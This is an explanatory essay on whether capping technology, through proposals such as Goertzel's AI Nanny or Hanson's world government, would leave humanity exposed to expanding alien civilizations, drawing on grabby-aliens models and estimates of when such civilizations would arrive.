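# Would a civilization held at a technological ceiling be defenseless against expanding alien civilizations?

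## What is a technological ceiling, and why might it leave a civilization defenseless?

A technological ceiling is a limit on how far a civilization may develop its technology, backed by an authority strong enough to enforce it. The authority could be a government or a guardian, meaning a superintelligent AI (one that reasons better than people in nearly every field) that is tasked with protecting humanity and has the power to keep people below the limit. Supporters of a ceiling fear that humanity may destroy itself with its own inventions, such as engineered plagues, runaway AI or weapons nobody has yet thought of, and they want to prevent people from making them.

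A ceiling is temporary if its builders intend to lift it and can, and permanent if nobody can lift it, whatever its builders intended. Technological maturity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having nearly every capability that physics allows, is far above any low ceiling. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* notes that people who give great moral weight to the far future usually mean a technologically mature future when they speak of a desirable one. Bostrom also lists permanent stagnation far below maturity as one of four kinds of existential risk, along with human extinction, so by his reckoning a permanent low ceiling is a disaster even if nobody ever attacks.

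The usual case for a ceiling is based on dangers that start on Earth, but a ceiling could also leave people exposed to dangers from elsewhere. Another civilization might have no ceiling and might have been spreading from star to star for a hundred million years. If people stopped inventing in 2100, they would face that civilization with only the technology they had then.

### Calls to stop

Proposals to give up technology differ in how much they would give up. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) reviews several in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* The inventor Ray Kurzweil favors "fine-grained relinquishment," which means abandoning particular dangerous lines of work and keeping the rest. The computer scientist Bill Joy and the environmental writer Bill McKibben would abandon far more, because they think technology has already gone far enough. Goertzel doubts either plan would work. If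 the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology next year, he writes, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity. Selective bans also get harder to enforce over time, because newer tools let people do more damage with less money, schooling and intelligence.

Other writers face the same obstacle. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues that humankind should not build machines with human-level or greater intelligence unless their makers can show that they are stable and obedient, but concedes that history gives little reason to count on such restraint. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some technology not yet invented might devastate civilization almost by default. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* summarizes him as arguing for states with much greater reach and surveillance powers, so that they can keep anyone from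 inventing it. Goertzel would have a machine enforce the restrictions.

### The AI Nanny

He calls the machine an AI Nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. It would delay the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence that he and Kurzweil expect, until people understand how to bring about a good one.

Goertzel gives a rough specification. The Nanny has general intelligence somewhat above the human level; it would stand above people as people stand above apes, which he counts as a modest gap. It connects to surveillance systems that cover both the internet and the physical world. It controls a very large force of robots and can reach into building systems, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its mind contains an explicit set of goals, and it takes whatever action it calculates will serve them best. Those goals include:

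- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
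- a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
- a mandate to stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals.

The ceiling is the mandate about threatening technologies, which bars people from building anything that could stop the Nanny from doing its job. Its height therefore depends on how capable the Nanny is, and Goertzel does not set a particular level or list forbidden inventions. The ceiling could rise if the Nanny became stronger, but if the Nanny stays about as intelligent as it was on its first day, the ceiling must stay about where it was then.

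How well the Nanny could respond to an outside threat depends heavily on the inhibition against raising its own intelligence. Goertzel includes this inhibition for safety. He says nobody knows how to build a machine that keeps human-friendly goals while it rewrites itself to massively superhuman intelligence, whereas building one that hardly rewrites itself is "merely" a very large and very difficult engineering project. He accepts the drawback for humanity, which is that the Nanny cannot make itself dramatically more intelligent during the 200 years. His wording rules out only rapid change, so the Nanny could still raise its intelligence slowly, though he gives no rate.

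He admits that the figure of 200 years is somewhat arbitrary, but he insists on an end because one premise of his case is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. Yet if the hard problems remain unsolved when the term runs out, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If somebody solves them after 20 years, people must still wait out the other 180. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when it is too late to undo it. The abstract of his later journal article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also allows for a Nanny whose designers mean it to forestall the Singularity "eternally". *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, adds the possibility of a Nanny that steps down when certain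 conditions hold. The approach of an alien fleet might be one of those conditions, whereas a Nanny with a fixed end date would stay in place regardless.

None of the listed goals concerns defense against outsiders, and the cameras and robots are there to watch and restrain people. Goertzel mentions aliens explicitly only once, in his reply to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel says this reasoning fits an AI among rivals of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals unless somebody secretly built one or it "encountered alien minds". If it did meet aliens of similar strength, it would no longer be unrivaled and, by his own account, his argument that it would not become power-hungry would no longer apply.

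A guardian of limited intelligence may also not be easier to build than a smarter one. TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg report an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the main reason for limiting the guardian's intelligence is much weaker. Builders who could make a safe Nanny would already be most of the way to building a far more capable safe guardian, which would be better to have when aliens arrive.

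### The long reflection and Hanson's world government

The long reflection is a gentler proposal, in which humanity would first reduce its existential risks to an acceptable level and then spend a long time working out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. The Global Priorities Institute gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might have to wait (quoted in MichaelA, *Quotes about the long reflection*, 2020). Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years, according to a summary quoted by the economist Robin Hanson (*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, 2021).

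Hanson also expects a ban on expansion, though he does not want one. He argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that human coordination has grown from foraging bands that enforced local norms to a world that enforces many norms globally. He observes that most people seem to want more governance and few want less. Within a few centuries, a strong world government may manage economic competition, population growth and the drift of values between generations, just when artificial life makes natural selection much faster.

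Interstellar colonies would threaten all of this. A colony light-years away could change its own rules, let its population explode, adopt new values and outcompete industries back home. Close control from Earth would be nearly impossible, because the colony's decisions couldn't wait years for approval. Even one group that escaped control and kept spreading could undo every success elsewhere. Hanson concludes that the authorities would be strongly tempted to forbid colonization beyond some manageable distance.

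In *Our Likely Future Filter* he treats such a government as the largest remaining part of the great filter, his name for everything that keeps dead matter from developing into a civilization visible from far away. He describes four possible outcomes. Free expeditions could leave the solar system and fill the galaxy with varied cultures. A catastrophe could prevent civilization from arising again in the half billion years that Earth can still support advanced life, though he thinks even a full nuclear war would fall well short of that. Expeditions could leave under permanent control from Earth, which he calls "crazy hard". Or a world government could entrench itself, become effectively immortal, and let nobody leave.

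Hanson's entrenched government settles into its final form after innovation has run out, when it only needs to maintain its capacities and its control of Earth. If innovation runs out because little remains to discover, Earth could be close to technological maturity while still occupying only one star system.

### A cap, a ban and an exempt guardian

Three restrictions are easily confused: a cap on technology, a ban on expansion, and a cap that binds people but leaves the guardian free to advance. They would weaken a civilization in different ways, or not at all.

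| Arrangement | People's technology | The authority's own abilities | Expansion into space |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Capped for 200 years, renewable | Slow growth in intelligence at most | No rule in the specification |
| Long reflection | No cap in the definition | No guardian in the definition | Postponed |
| Hanson's world government | Free until innovation runs out | The same | Banned, perhaps forever |
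| Exempt guardian | Capped | Free to reach maturity | Open either way |

A civilization with a cap on technology but no ban on expansion might spread slowly, using whatever ships the cap permits, and would be large but technologically backward. One with only a ban on expansion would be small, though perhaps as advanced as any other. In a fight, it would have the matter and energy of one planetary system against an opponent with those of thousands or millions. Evidence that a ban on expansion is dangerous therefore does not show that a cap on technology is dangerous, or vice versa.

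*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes something close to an exempt guardian, one that is not bound by the ceiling it enforces. A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. It could be a superintelligent machine that is almost undetectable in daily life and enforces only a few background conditions, including security. People under such a machine could live with the technology of the twentieth century or the twenty-second. Their defense would depend on what the machine could do, and nothing in the arrangement prevents it from developing technology for itself that it denies to everyone else.

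Goertzel's Nanny gives up this advantage by design. *Survival Strategies* (2008) makes the general point that a single intelligent system, unlike a group of competing ones, must keep improving its understanding of its environment to survive, which suggests that the loss is serious. A Nanny can keep learning facts without becoming more intelligent, but it is doubtful that this would be enough against an alien civilization with a long lead.

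A careful guardian concerned only with defense might still forbid expansion, one reason being that expansion has its own dangers. *Survival Strategies* raises the possibility that self-replicating probes go wrong on the way out, evolve, and return to compete with the system that sent them. Hanson prefers a future in which free colonists fill the galaxy, but he concedes in *Our Likely Future Filter* that Earth may then soon have to contest control of its own planet with their strange and powerful descendants. A civilization that stays home has fewer allies elsewhere, but also fewer descendants who might try to take its planet.

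### The argument in six premises

Laid out in full, the argument that a ceiling leaves a civilization defenseless runs like this:

1. Expanding civilizations exist, that is, civilizations that keep spreading through space and using what they reach.
2. One of them will reach us.
3. It will be stronger than we are, because we stopped.
4. It will displace or harm us.
5. Nobody will be able to lift the ceiling in time.
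6. Without the ceiling, we could have held our own.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. The ceiling doesn't make humanity less safe if no alien civilization expands, if none that expands ever gets here, or if those that arrive are weaker than us or strong but harmless. If the guardian can detect them coming and lift the ceiling early enough for humanity to catch up, humanity has lost only time.

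That last escape works only if the ceiling is actually lifted, and intending to lift it doesn't guarantee that. Hanson objects to the long reflection for this reason. He thinks people would get used to a static world and many would come to see it as proper. If ending it took a strong consensus, a small group could block the end indefinitely. The same objection applies to Goertzel's 200-year period, which can be renewed. A guardian that refuses to change its goals and a population that has known nothing else for several generations are poorly placed to notice when the ceiling should end.

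The claim that we could have held our own without a ceiling is the easiest of the six to overlook. Suppose a civilization with a lead of a hundred million years arrives and takes the solar system. The ceiling is to blame only if an uncapped humanity would have kept it. What a ceiling adds to the danger is a difference between two probabilities:

P(harm from outsiders, given a ceiling) − P(harm from outsiders, given no ceiling)

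This difference is zero if no outsiders come, or if they come and would win with or without the ceiling. Describing the outsiders as overwhelmingly powerful therefore weakens the case against the ceiling. The case is strongest if the outsiders could defeat a capped Earth but an uncapped Earth could resist or deter them. Technologically mature outsiders might meet this condition, since a civilization that started later could in principle reach the same maximum level of technology.

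The argument requires all six premises to be true. If each has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. At 0.5 each, it is one in 64. These figures are only illustrations, and even a one in 64 chance of losing everything would be a serious risk. But they show that the argument may not make its conclusion likely even if each premise is fairly likely.

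### Who makes the argument

The writers who raise this danger support different parts of it. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson writes that a ban on expansion should put any civilization "at a great disadvantage" if it ever encounters a "grabby" one, his word for a civilization that expands and visibly changes whatever it takes over. He does not say how the disadvantage would play out, and he moves on at once to why governments would give it little weight. His remark is also about limits on expansion rather than technology, since a civilization that stays home may still have all the technology there is.

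Miller and Felton (2017) give a fuller version in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, where they consider why aliens would spread at all. They argue that even a peaceful species content to stay in its own system should realize that evolution could easily produce an imperialistic or murderous race elsewhere. A species that leaves its neighborhood empty risks losing the resources there to others and eventually being no match for them, so colonizing it "might be a prudent means of self-defense". The same reasoning would apply to humans. It also gives some support to the first premise, because even unambitious civilizations would share this motive for expansion. But Miller and Felton say only that colonizing "might" be prudent, and they advise taking territory early, which a civilization could do with fairly modest technology. A guardian could also do it on behalf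 of people it was holding under a technological cap.

The economist Wim Naudé comes closest to making the whole argument in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and he is the one who applies it to limits on technology. He presents it as a thought experiment. He argues that any advanced civilization humans meet is likely to be an artificial intelligence, possibly with a head start of hundreds of millions of years, and gives two reasons to fear it. The first is the dark forest argument, which he works through with small game trees. It holds that civilizations that cannot trust each other should hide and should destroy any others they detect. The second is his "Galactic Colonization Imperative", which holds that growth strains the finite resources of any one planet and that natural selection may favor civilizations that move outward.

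He draws three policy conclusions from this. First, humanity should speed up its development of AI, both to narrow the technological gap with aliens and because it may need AI to detect and resist them. Second, it should keep its economy growing until it is rich and capable enough to build such an AI and expand into the galaxy. Failure would resemble the fate of Easter Island after its people could no longer build ocean-going canoes. Third, it should put more work into the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no evidence of aliens. He says that holding back AI and growth would "heighten humanity's exposure to existential risks, not lower it."

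Naudé closes by suggesting that humanity keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to grow as fast as possible in order to expand. He also acknowledges that human bias may have influenced both of his arguments for fearing aliens, since artificial minds did not evolve under the pressures that made humans suspicious of strangers.

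He says little about the AI Nanny, although his conclusions count against it. He writes that efforts to build one have not succeeded, and he quotes Goertzel as saying that nobody has any idea how to do such a thing. In Goertzel's 2011 essay, that sentence is about building a friendly AI that keeps its values while it improves itself to massively superhuman intelligence. Goertzel thinks an AI Nanny is feasible, and he proposes it because he thinks that kind of friendly AI is not.

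The larger difficulty is that Naudé's version of the sixth premise gives too little weight to other catastrophes. He writes in a footnote that without a human-level general AI, humanity may eventually face extinction at the hands of an alien one, if no other catastrophe comes first, while with it there is "at least a small probability of survival". But a civilization has to survive its own inventions before it can meet anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncapped humanity has a 50 percent chance of destroying itself and a capped humanity a 10 percent chance, and that the uncapped survivors would be perfectly safe from aliens. Humanity is still more likely to survive under the ceiling if the capped survivors' chance of losing to aliens is below about 44 percent, since 0.9 × 0.56 is roughly 0.5. Naudé himself opens by warning that nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the right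 values, so he can hardly treat the risk from hurrying as negligible.

Defenders of a ceiling might cite the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that a set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton that had them could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks. The threshold appears to be low, and present human intelligence already exceeds it. Defenders could then argue that a ceiling at roughly today's level would only delay humanity, because a careful, unified humanity could later have everything it forgoes now.

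The step fails for a permanent ceiling, because a civilization passes the threshold by using what it has to develop what it lacks, and a permanent ceiling prevents that. For a temporary ceiling, the step depends on the word "singleton". In the guide, being a singleton means having internal coordination and no opponents. An expanding civilization on its way to Earth would be an opponent, so the threshold applies only if there isn't one, and it can't tell us how a capped civilization would fare if there were. Bostrom's definition of a singleton likewise excludes a world government on Earth if there are alien civilizations within reach.

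## If expanding civilizations exist, when would one reach us?

Nobody has ever seen an expanding civilization, so we can only estimate an arrival date from indirect evidence: Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people, the universe is 13.8 billion years old, and the sky looks empty. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses these facts in a three-parameter model. It estimates that expanding civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

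That meeting date applies only if our descendants are expanding too. The model's geometry implies that a civilization that stays at home would wait about twice as long.

In the model, all "grabby" (or "loud") civilizations spread in every direction at the same constant speed, and each lasts unless another displaces it. A civilization that doesn't expand, doesn't last or doesn't leave a visible mark is "quiet". A civilization permanently banned from expanding would therefore be quiet, however good its technology.

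### Hard steps and the early arrival of humans

The model starts from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Nonliving matter had to go through several steps to become people, perhaps including the first living cell, the first complex cell and the first animal. Some of these may be "hard steps", meaning they are so improbable that they would take, on average, far longer than a planet stays habitable.

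Suppose one hard step takes *a* years on average. Over a much shorter period *T*, the chance of completing it is about *T*/*a*. If a planet must complete *n* hard steps in a fixed order, the chance that it finishes all of them in time is approximately

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The difficulties, *a₁* to *aₙ*, determine how small the chance is, but how quickly it grows with time depends only on *n*, the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, since a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to turn cancerous. Any one cell is very unlikely to acquire them all, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 percent of people develop cancer.

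Carter's model can also be used to estimate the number of hard steps, *n*. On the few planets that complete every step within the habitable window, *T*, each step takes about *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, regardless of its difficulty, because planets where a step took its typical time never finished and are not counted. The time left over at the end has the same average. Hanson and colleagues give Earth a habitable window of about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into it, and about 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life. Setting 5.4/(*n* + 1) equal to each of these figures gives 12.5 steps and 3.9 steps, respectively. They take 6 as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

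The two data points differ by a factor of three, so they are weak evidence for a central parameter, but the power law makes humans look surprisingly early for almost any value in that range. About 95 percent of stars outlast the sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If a planet around a small star stays habitable ten times as long as Earth, then at *n* = 6 it has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 percent of civilizations for nearly every combination of settings that Hanson and colleagues try. Even if no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years, humans are still in roughly the earliest tenth with six hard steps.

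Their explanation is that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline for civilizations like ours, because none can arise in space that is already held. Humans looked early compared with later civilizations, but those will never exist, and humans are fairly typical of the civilizations that appear before the deadline.

The obvious alternative explanation is that planets around small stars are poorly suited to life. Many such planets keep one face permanently toward their star, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that favoring larger stars doesn't remove the puzzle unless small stars are excluded almost entirely, which assumes that advanced life can only develop much as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, for example, and most of these problems would hardly matter there. The reply is reasonable, but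 it relies on our ignorance of other ways life might develop, and it supports the deadline only to the extent that such ways exist.

### Birth rate, speed and selection at the frontier

The second parameter is how often expanding civilizations arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from today's date. They assume that a civilization like ours has some chance of giving rise to an expanding one within about ten million years, and that our time and place are not unusual. Today's date is then a random draw from the dates when expanding civilizations arise. If they arose much less often, they would typically arise far later than today. Hanson and colleagues say they can estimate the rate this way to within about a factor of two.

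The method works even if humans never expand, because the date when a civilization could have started to spread is just as informative as the date when one did. A guardian that forbade all expansion tomorrow would therefore leave the evidence unchanged. But the method assumes that expanding civilizations exist and estimates how common they are, so it can't show that there are any.

The third parameter, the speed of expansion, is estimated from the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. Light emitted at a given date in the past has had time to reach us from anywhere within a certain distance, but a civilization that began expanding then at speed *s* would have reached us only from within a smaller distance. The smaller region makes up (*s*/*c*)³ of the larger one's volume, where *c* is the speed of light. That fraction is one eighth at half the speed of light, about 42 percent at three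 quarters and 73 percent at nine tenths. At high speeds, most of the expanding civilizations we might have seen would already have reached us, and we would not be here to look for them.

A new civilization could see slow expanders from many places, and they would cover large parts of its sky. Since astronomers see nothing like this, Hanson and colleagues find speeds below about a third of the speed of light very unlikely and conclude that expanders travel at more than half the speed of light. This inference fails if expansion leaves no mark we would notice, a possibility that *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises.

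Hanson has a separate reason to expect fast expansion: selection at the frontier favors fast colonizers. An expanding civilization advances by stopping at a source of materials, developing it for a while, and sending ships onward. Some groups settle down, while others leave early and reach the next empty system first, so the next departures come from the early leavers' descendants. After thousands of stops, everyone at the front comes from a long line of groups that moved on quickly. The founders' motives have almost no effect on this outcome. Hanson and colleagues note that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have often spread into empty territory in the same way.

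This kind of selection requires groups that differ and are free to leave, so it cannot begin in a civilization that never lets anyone go. A central authority that kept control of its colonies could also stop it. The argument is therefore a good reason to think that expanders are fast once nobody controls them. It is much weaker evidence about how many civilizations let colonists leave, and Hanson expects that many governments would not let them.

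### Meeting time and arrival time

After estimating all three parameters, Hanson and colleagues simulate many universes and record how long each new expanding civilization takes to meet another. They publish exact figures for two scenarios. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light and *n* = 6, 1 percent meet another within 19 million years, 25 percent within 488 million and 75 percent within 2.2 billion. At three quarters of the speed of light and *n* = 12, those times drop to 6 million, 188 million and 882 million years. The waits are shorter in the second scenario partly because civilizations arise closer together in time and space when *n* is higher.

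A civilization that stays at home needs a different figure, the arrival time. If another civilization's front is a distance *D* away and approaching at speed *s*, it reaches us after *D*/*s*. If we start expanding toward it now at the same speed, the gap closes at 2*s* and the fronts meet after *D*/(2*s*), half the time the other front would have taken to reach our home.

"Exactly halfway" holds only in the model's own time coordinate, because the universe expands while the fronts travel. Hanson and colleagues measure distance on a grid that stretches with the universe and adjust time to match. In their main calculations, ordinary clock time grows as the cube of model time. Take the meeting at 488 million years and suppose that our expansion would have begun today, when the universe is 13.787 billion years old:

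1. At the meeting, the universe is 14.275 billion years old, or 1.0354 times its present age.
2. The cube root of 1.0354 is 1.0117, so model time has grown by 1.17 percent.
3. The arrival takes twice as much model time, which is growth of 2.33 percent.
4. The cube of 1.0233 is 1.0716, which makes the universe 14.77 billion years old on arrival.

The front therefore arrives about 990 million years from now. The other published figures convert in the same way.

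| Scenario | Event | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = c/2, n = 6 | Meeting, if we expand | 19 million years | 488 million | 2.2 billion |
| s = c/2, n = 6 | Arrival, if we stay home | 38 million years | 990 million | 4.7 billion |
| s = 3c/4, n = 12 | Meeting, if we expand | 6 million years | 188 million | 882 million |
| s = 3c/4, n = 12 | Arrival, if we stay home | 12 million years | 380 million | 1.8 billion |

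The arrival rows are illustrations derived from the published meeting times. They treat every simulated civilization as if it had started today, but the simulated starting dates vary widely. In the slower scenario, half of them fall between about 15 and 21 billion years after the Big Bang.

The doubling holds under a different conversion from model time to clock time. Hanson and colleagues note that letting clock time grow as the tenth power of model time fits the real expansion of the universe better over the period they consider. Applying this conversion to the same meeting times changes the two later arrivals in the slower scenario only slightly, to about 990 million and 4.8 billion years. The meeting times themselves would get shorter, however, because the change acts much like a higher *n*.

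The simulated arrival times may be too long or too short for us. They may be too long because the simulation deletes any civilization born inside space that another has already taken, including the space we would have taken. If we stay home, that space remains open, and another civilization could arise there and reach us before the more distant front does. The times may be too short because the averages include civilizations that can already see a neighbor when they start. We see none, which rules out some of the nearest neighbors. But seeing none also makes the slower scenario less likely, because more than three quarters of new expanders in it can see another from the start. That favors the faster scenario, in which the waits are shorter.

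These waits are much longer than most proposed ceilings would last. The 1st-percentile arrival time in the faster scenario, 12 million years, is 60,000 times the AI Nanny's 200-year term. Among temporary ceilings, only the longest versions of the long reflection come anywhere near the early end of the range. If the model is roughly right, the second premise of the case against a ceiling, that an expanding civilization will reach us, is a serious worry only if the ceiling is permanent or people keep renewing it for millions of years.

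A civilization under a permanent ceiling may lose its planet to natural causes before aliens arrive. Hanson and colleagues give complex life on Earth about 1.1 billion more years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites models that put the end of the biosphere, or at least of land plants, 1.0 to 1.9 billion years away. Only a little over a quarter of arrivals come within 1.1 billion years in the slower scenario, and perhaps half do in the faster one. So in many of these simulated histories, and in most of the slower ones, a civilization with a low permanent ceiling loses its planet to heat or failing plants before aliens reach it. A civilization that survives that long must have enough technology to protect Earth or live elsewhere.

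### How far away the neighbors are

The waits are long because expanding civilizations are rare. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, counting many small ones. At the galaxy density they use, that many galaxies would fill a cube between about 370 million and 2.5 billion light-years on a side. Most expanders start at distances like these, far outside the Milky Way.

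They can therefore reach us only by crossing the gaps between galaxies. The physicist S. Jay Olson, whose expansion models Hanson's group later simplified, argues in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2018) that a fair share of civilizations that have settled an entire galaxy should go on to others. They have mastered travel between stars, they want distant resources, and none of the usual reasons for staying home has stopped them. Travel between galaxies, he argues, takes longer but is otherwise not much harder. He says his conclusions hold if about one in ten of these civilizations continue, but would need revision if only one in a thousand did.

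Quiet civilizations could be much closer, but they are also rare in the model unless almost none of them ever expand. At *n* = 6, there must be over 10,000 quiet civilizations for each expanding one before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. Before we should expect one to be active there now, the ratio must be over ten million, even if quiet civilizations last a million years each. These figures assume expansion at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, the first required ratio is eight times smaller and the second is four times smaller.

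If *R* is high, humans are unlikely to spread, because a civilization like ours has only a one in *R* chance of doing so. Hanson and colleagues mention that a civilization that wants to expand might instead go extinct or become "permanently and strongly limited." A permanent ceiling could be such a limit. If most civilizations adopt one, *R* could be enormous.

In this model, widespread ceilings would not make the universe safer for a capped humanity. The number of expanding civilizations is estimated from our date and the empty sky, so raising *R* adds quiet civilizations without removing any expanders. Humanity would be safe only if every civilization were capped. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), a paper on how full of civilizations the universe is likely to be, considers such a universal ceiling as a way to reconcile a crowded universe with a silent one, but dismisses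 it as a "strong, contrived and unfounded assumption". That seems right, since a single exception in millions of galaxies would be enough to start an expansion.

### What if there were no hard steps?

In 2021, Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills and colleagues have since published one based on the history of Earth's surface and its life.

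Humans appeared surprisingly late in Earth's habitable lifetime. Carter reasoned that if intelligent life evolved easily, it should have appeared much earlier, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can think of several, the best documented being a lack of oxygen. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, but Earth's air contained almost none for about the first half of the planet's history. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. Humans may have appeared late because Earth could not support them earlier, even if each evolutionary step was likely once conditions allowed it.

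They also question whether events that seem to have happened only once were improbable. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a trace, or the first lineage to succeed may have filled the available space and kept others from repeating the step. They do not claim to have refuted Carter, and they concede that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, as his model predicts. They propose a test: if there are no hard steps, telescopes should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

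If they are right, the model loses its estimate of *n* and much, but not all, of its case for a deadline. When planets can last for trillions of years and small stars are as suitable as large ones, Hanson and colleagues find humans in the earliest 1 percent even at the lowest powers they try. The puzzle of why humans appeared so early therefore disappears only if the assumptions about hard steps and long-lived planets are both wrong.

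Olson's earlier calculations include no power law and give long-lived planets no advantage, because they assume that advanced life appears between 4.5 and 6 billion years after an Earth-like planet forms. Without expanders, civilizations like ours appear in his calculations at an average of 14.9 to 17.1 billion years after the Big Bang, depending on how often gamma-ray bursts and similar disasters interrupt evolution. Our own date is then "slightly early but completely unsurprising", so no deadline is needed to explain it.

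Olson then adds expanders and estimates how common they could be in 81 scenarios, which combine nine expansion speeds from a tenth to nine tenths of the speed of light, three histories of disasters, and three assumptions about whether humans arrived at the average time or later. In a typical scenario, roughly one expander appears every billion years in a sphere about 5 billion light-years in radius, which holds perhaps a hundred million large galaxies. So Olson reaches the same conclusion as Hanson's group, that expanders are extremely rare, without using hard steps.

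Olson gives no meeting or arrival times, but his method bears on them. In his baseline history, humans appear at an average time only if expanders lower the average date at which civilizations appear from 14.9 billion years to 13.75 billion. Expanders can do this by preventing only the latest civilizations, which suggests that they fill most of space several billion years from now. If humans are latecomers instead, expanders must be more common, by a factor of about 13 if they expand at half the speed of light, and must already have filled more of space. His models therefore allow arrivals well after Hanson's range, and they are not evidence that expanders exist.

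The most recent model, from Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), makes almost no biological assumptions. Its only inputs are the rate at which galaxies produce expanding "infections" (such as self-copying probes), the speed at which infections spread, and the earliest date they could start. If they could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Arrival dates are therefore very sensitive to the rate, which nobody has measured. The universe would be nearly full already if the rate were slightly above these thresholds, and almost empty if it were far below them.

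### Which observers to count

All the models use anthropic reasoning to choose among these rates, which means reasoning from the fact that we exist where and when we do. Hanson's group implicitly relies on the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers who actually exist. Their class is, in effect, civilizations that have not yet started to expand. Without expanders, the universe would eventually contain a huge number of such civilizations, most of them much later than us, so our early date would be a remarkable coincidence. Hanson's group therefore takes our date as evidence that expanders are coming, because expanders would prevent most of the later civilizations from arising and so make our date ordinary.

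In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook rebuilt the model under several anthropic assumptions, including a decision-theoretic approach that Finnveden had used in 2019. Even under Hanson's own assumptions, he disputes the finding that self-sampling implies expanding civilizations in our future. Hanson's reply, Overcoming Bias' *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, quotes him as saying that his results "fail to replicate" it. The disagreement is in an appendix about how to use Earth's remaining 1.1 billion years as evidence for *n*. Hanson's group used the same period to get its lower figure of 3.9 steps. So even people who accept both hard steps and self-sampling can disagree about whether the deadline follows.

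The main rival to self-sampling is the self-indication assumption, which gives a hypothesis more weight the more observers like us it predicts. Under this assumption, the argument from our early date no longer works. Self-sampling lowers the probability of a universe with many late civilizations because we would be a small fraction of the total. Self-indication multiplies the probability by that same total, which cancels the reduction. The weight then depends on how many civilizations exist at our date and in our situation, and later ones make no difference.

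But self-indication produces a different argument for expanders. Olson had already moved to it in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), and Kipping works out a simple version. Let *X* be the number of fronts that should have reached a typical galaxy by now, so a fraction e⁻ˣ of galaxies is still untouched. Suppose civilizations like ours become more common in proportion to expanders. The number of them in untouched space is then proportional to *X*e⁻ˣ. Few civilizations arise if *X* is small, and little room remains if *X* is large, so the number is greatest at *X* = 1, when about 63 percent of the universe is full. That is not far from the 40 to 50 percent that Hanson's group reaches by another method.

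Kipping warns against running his model far into the future, because stars will form more slowly and eventually burn out, but it can still give a rough date over the next few billion years. If *X* is 1 today and nobody has reached us, our chance of remaining untouched falls to one half when *X* has grown by 0.69. If infections could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, that will happen in about 1.3 billion years under his formula for a universe that doesn't expand, or about 1.8 billion years under his formula for a universe that contains only matter. Dark energy, which both formulas leave out, would delay it somewhat. These figures are illustrative, but they fall within the range of arrival times derived from Hanson's model, even though the calculation uses no hard steps and doesn't depend on the speed of expansion.

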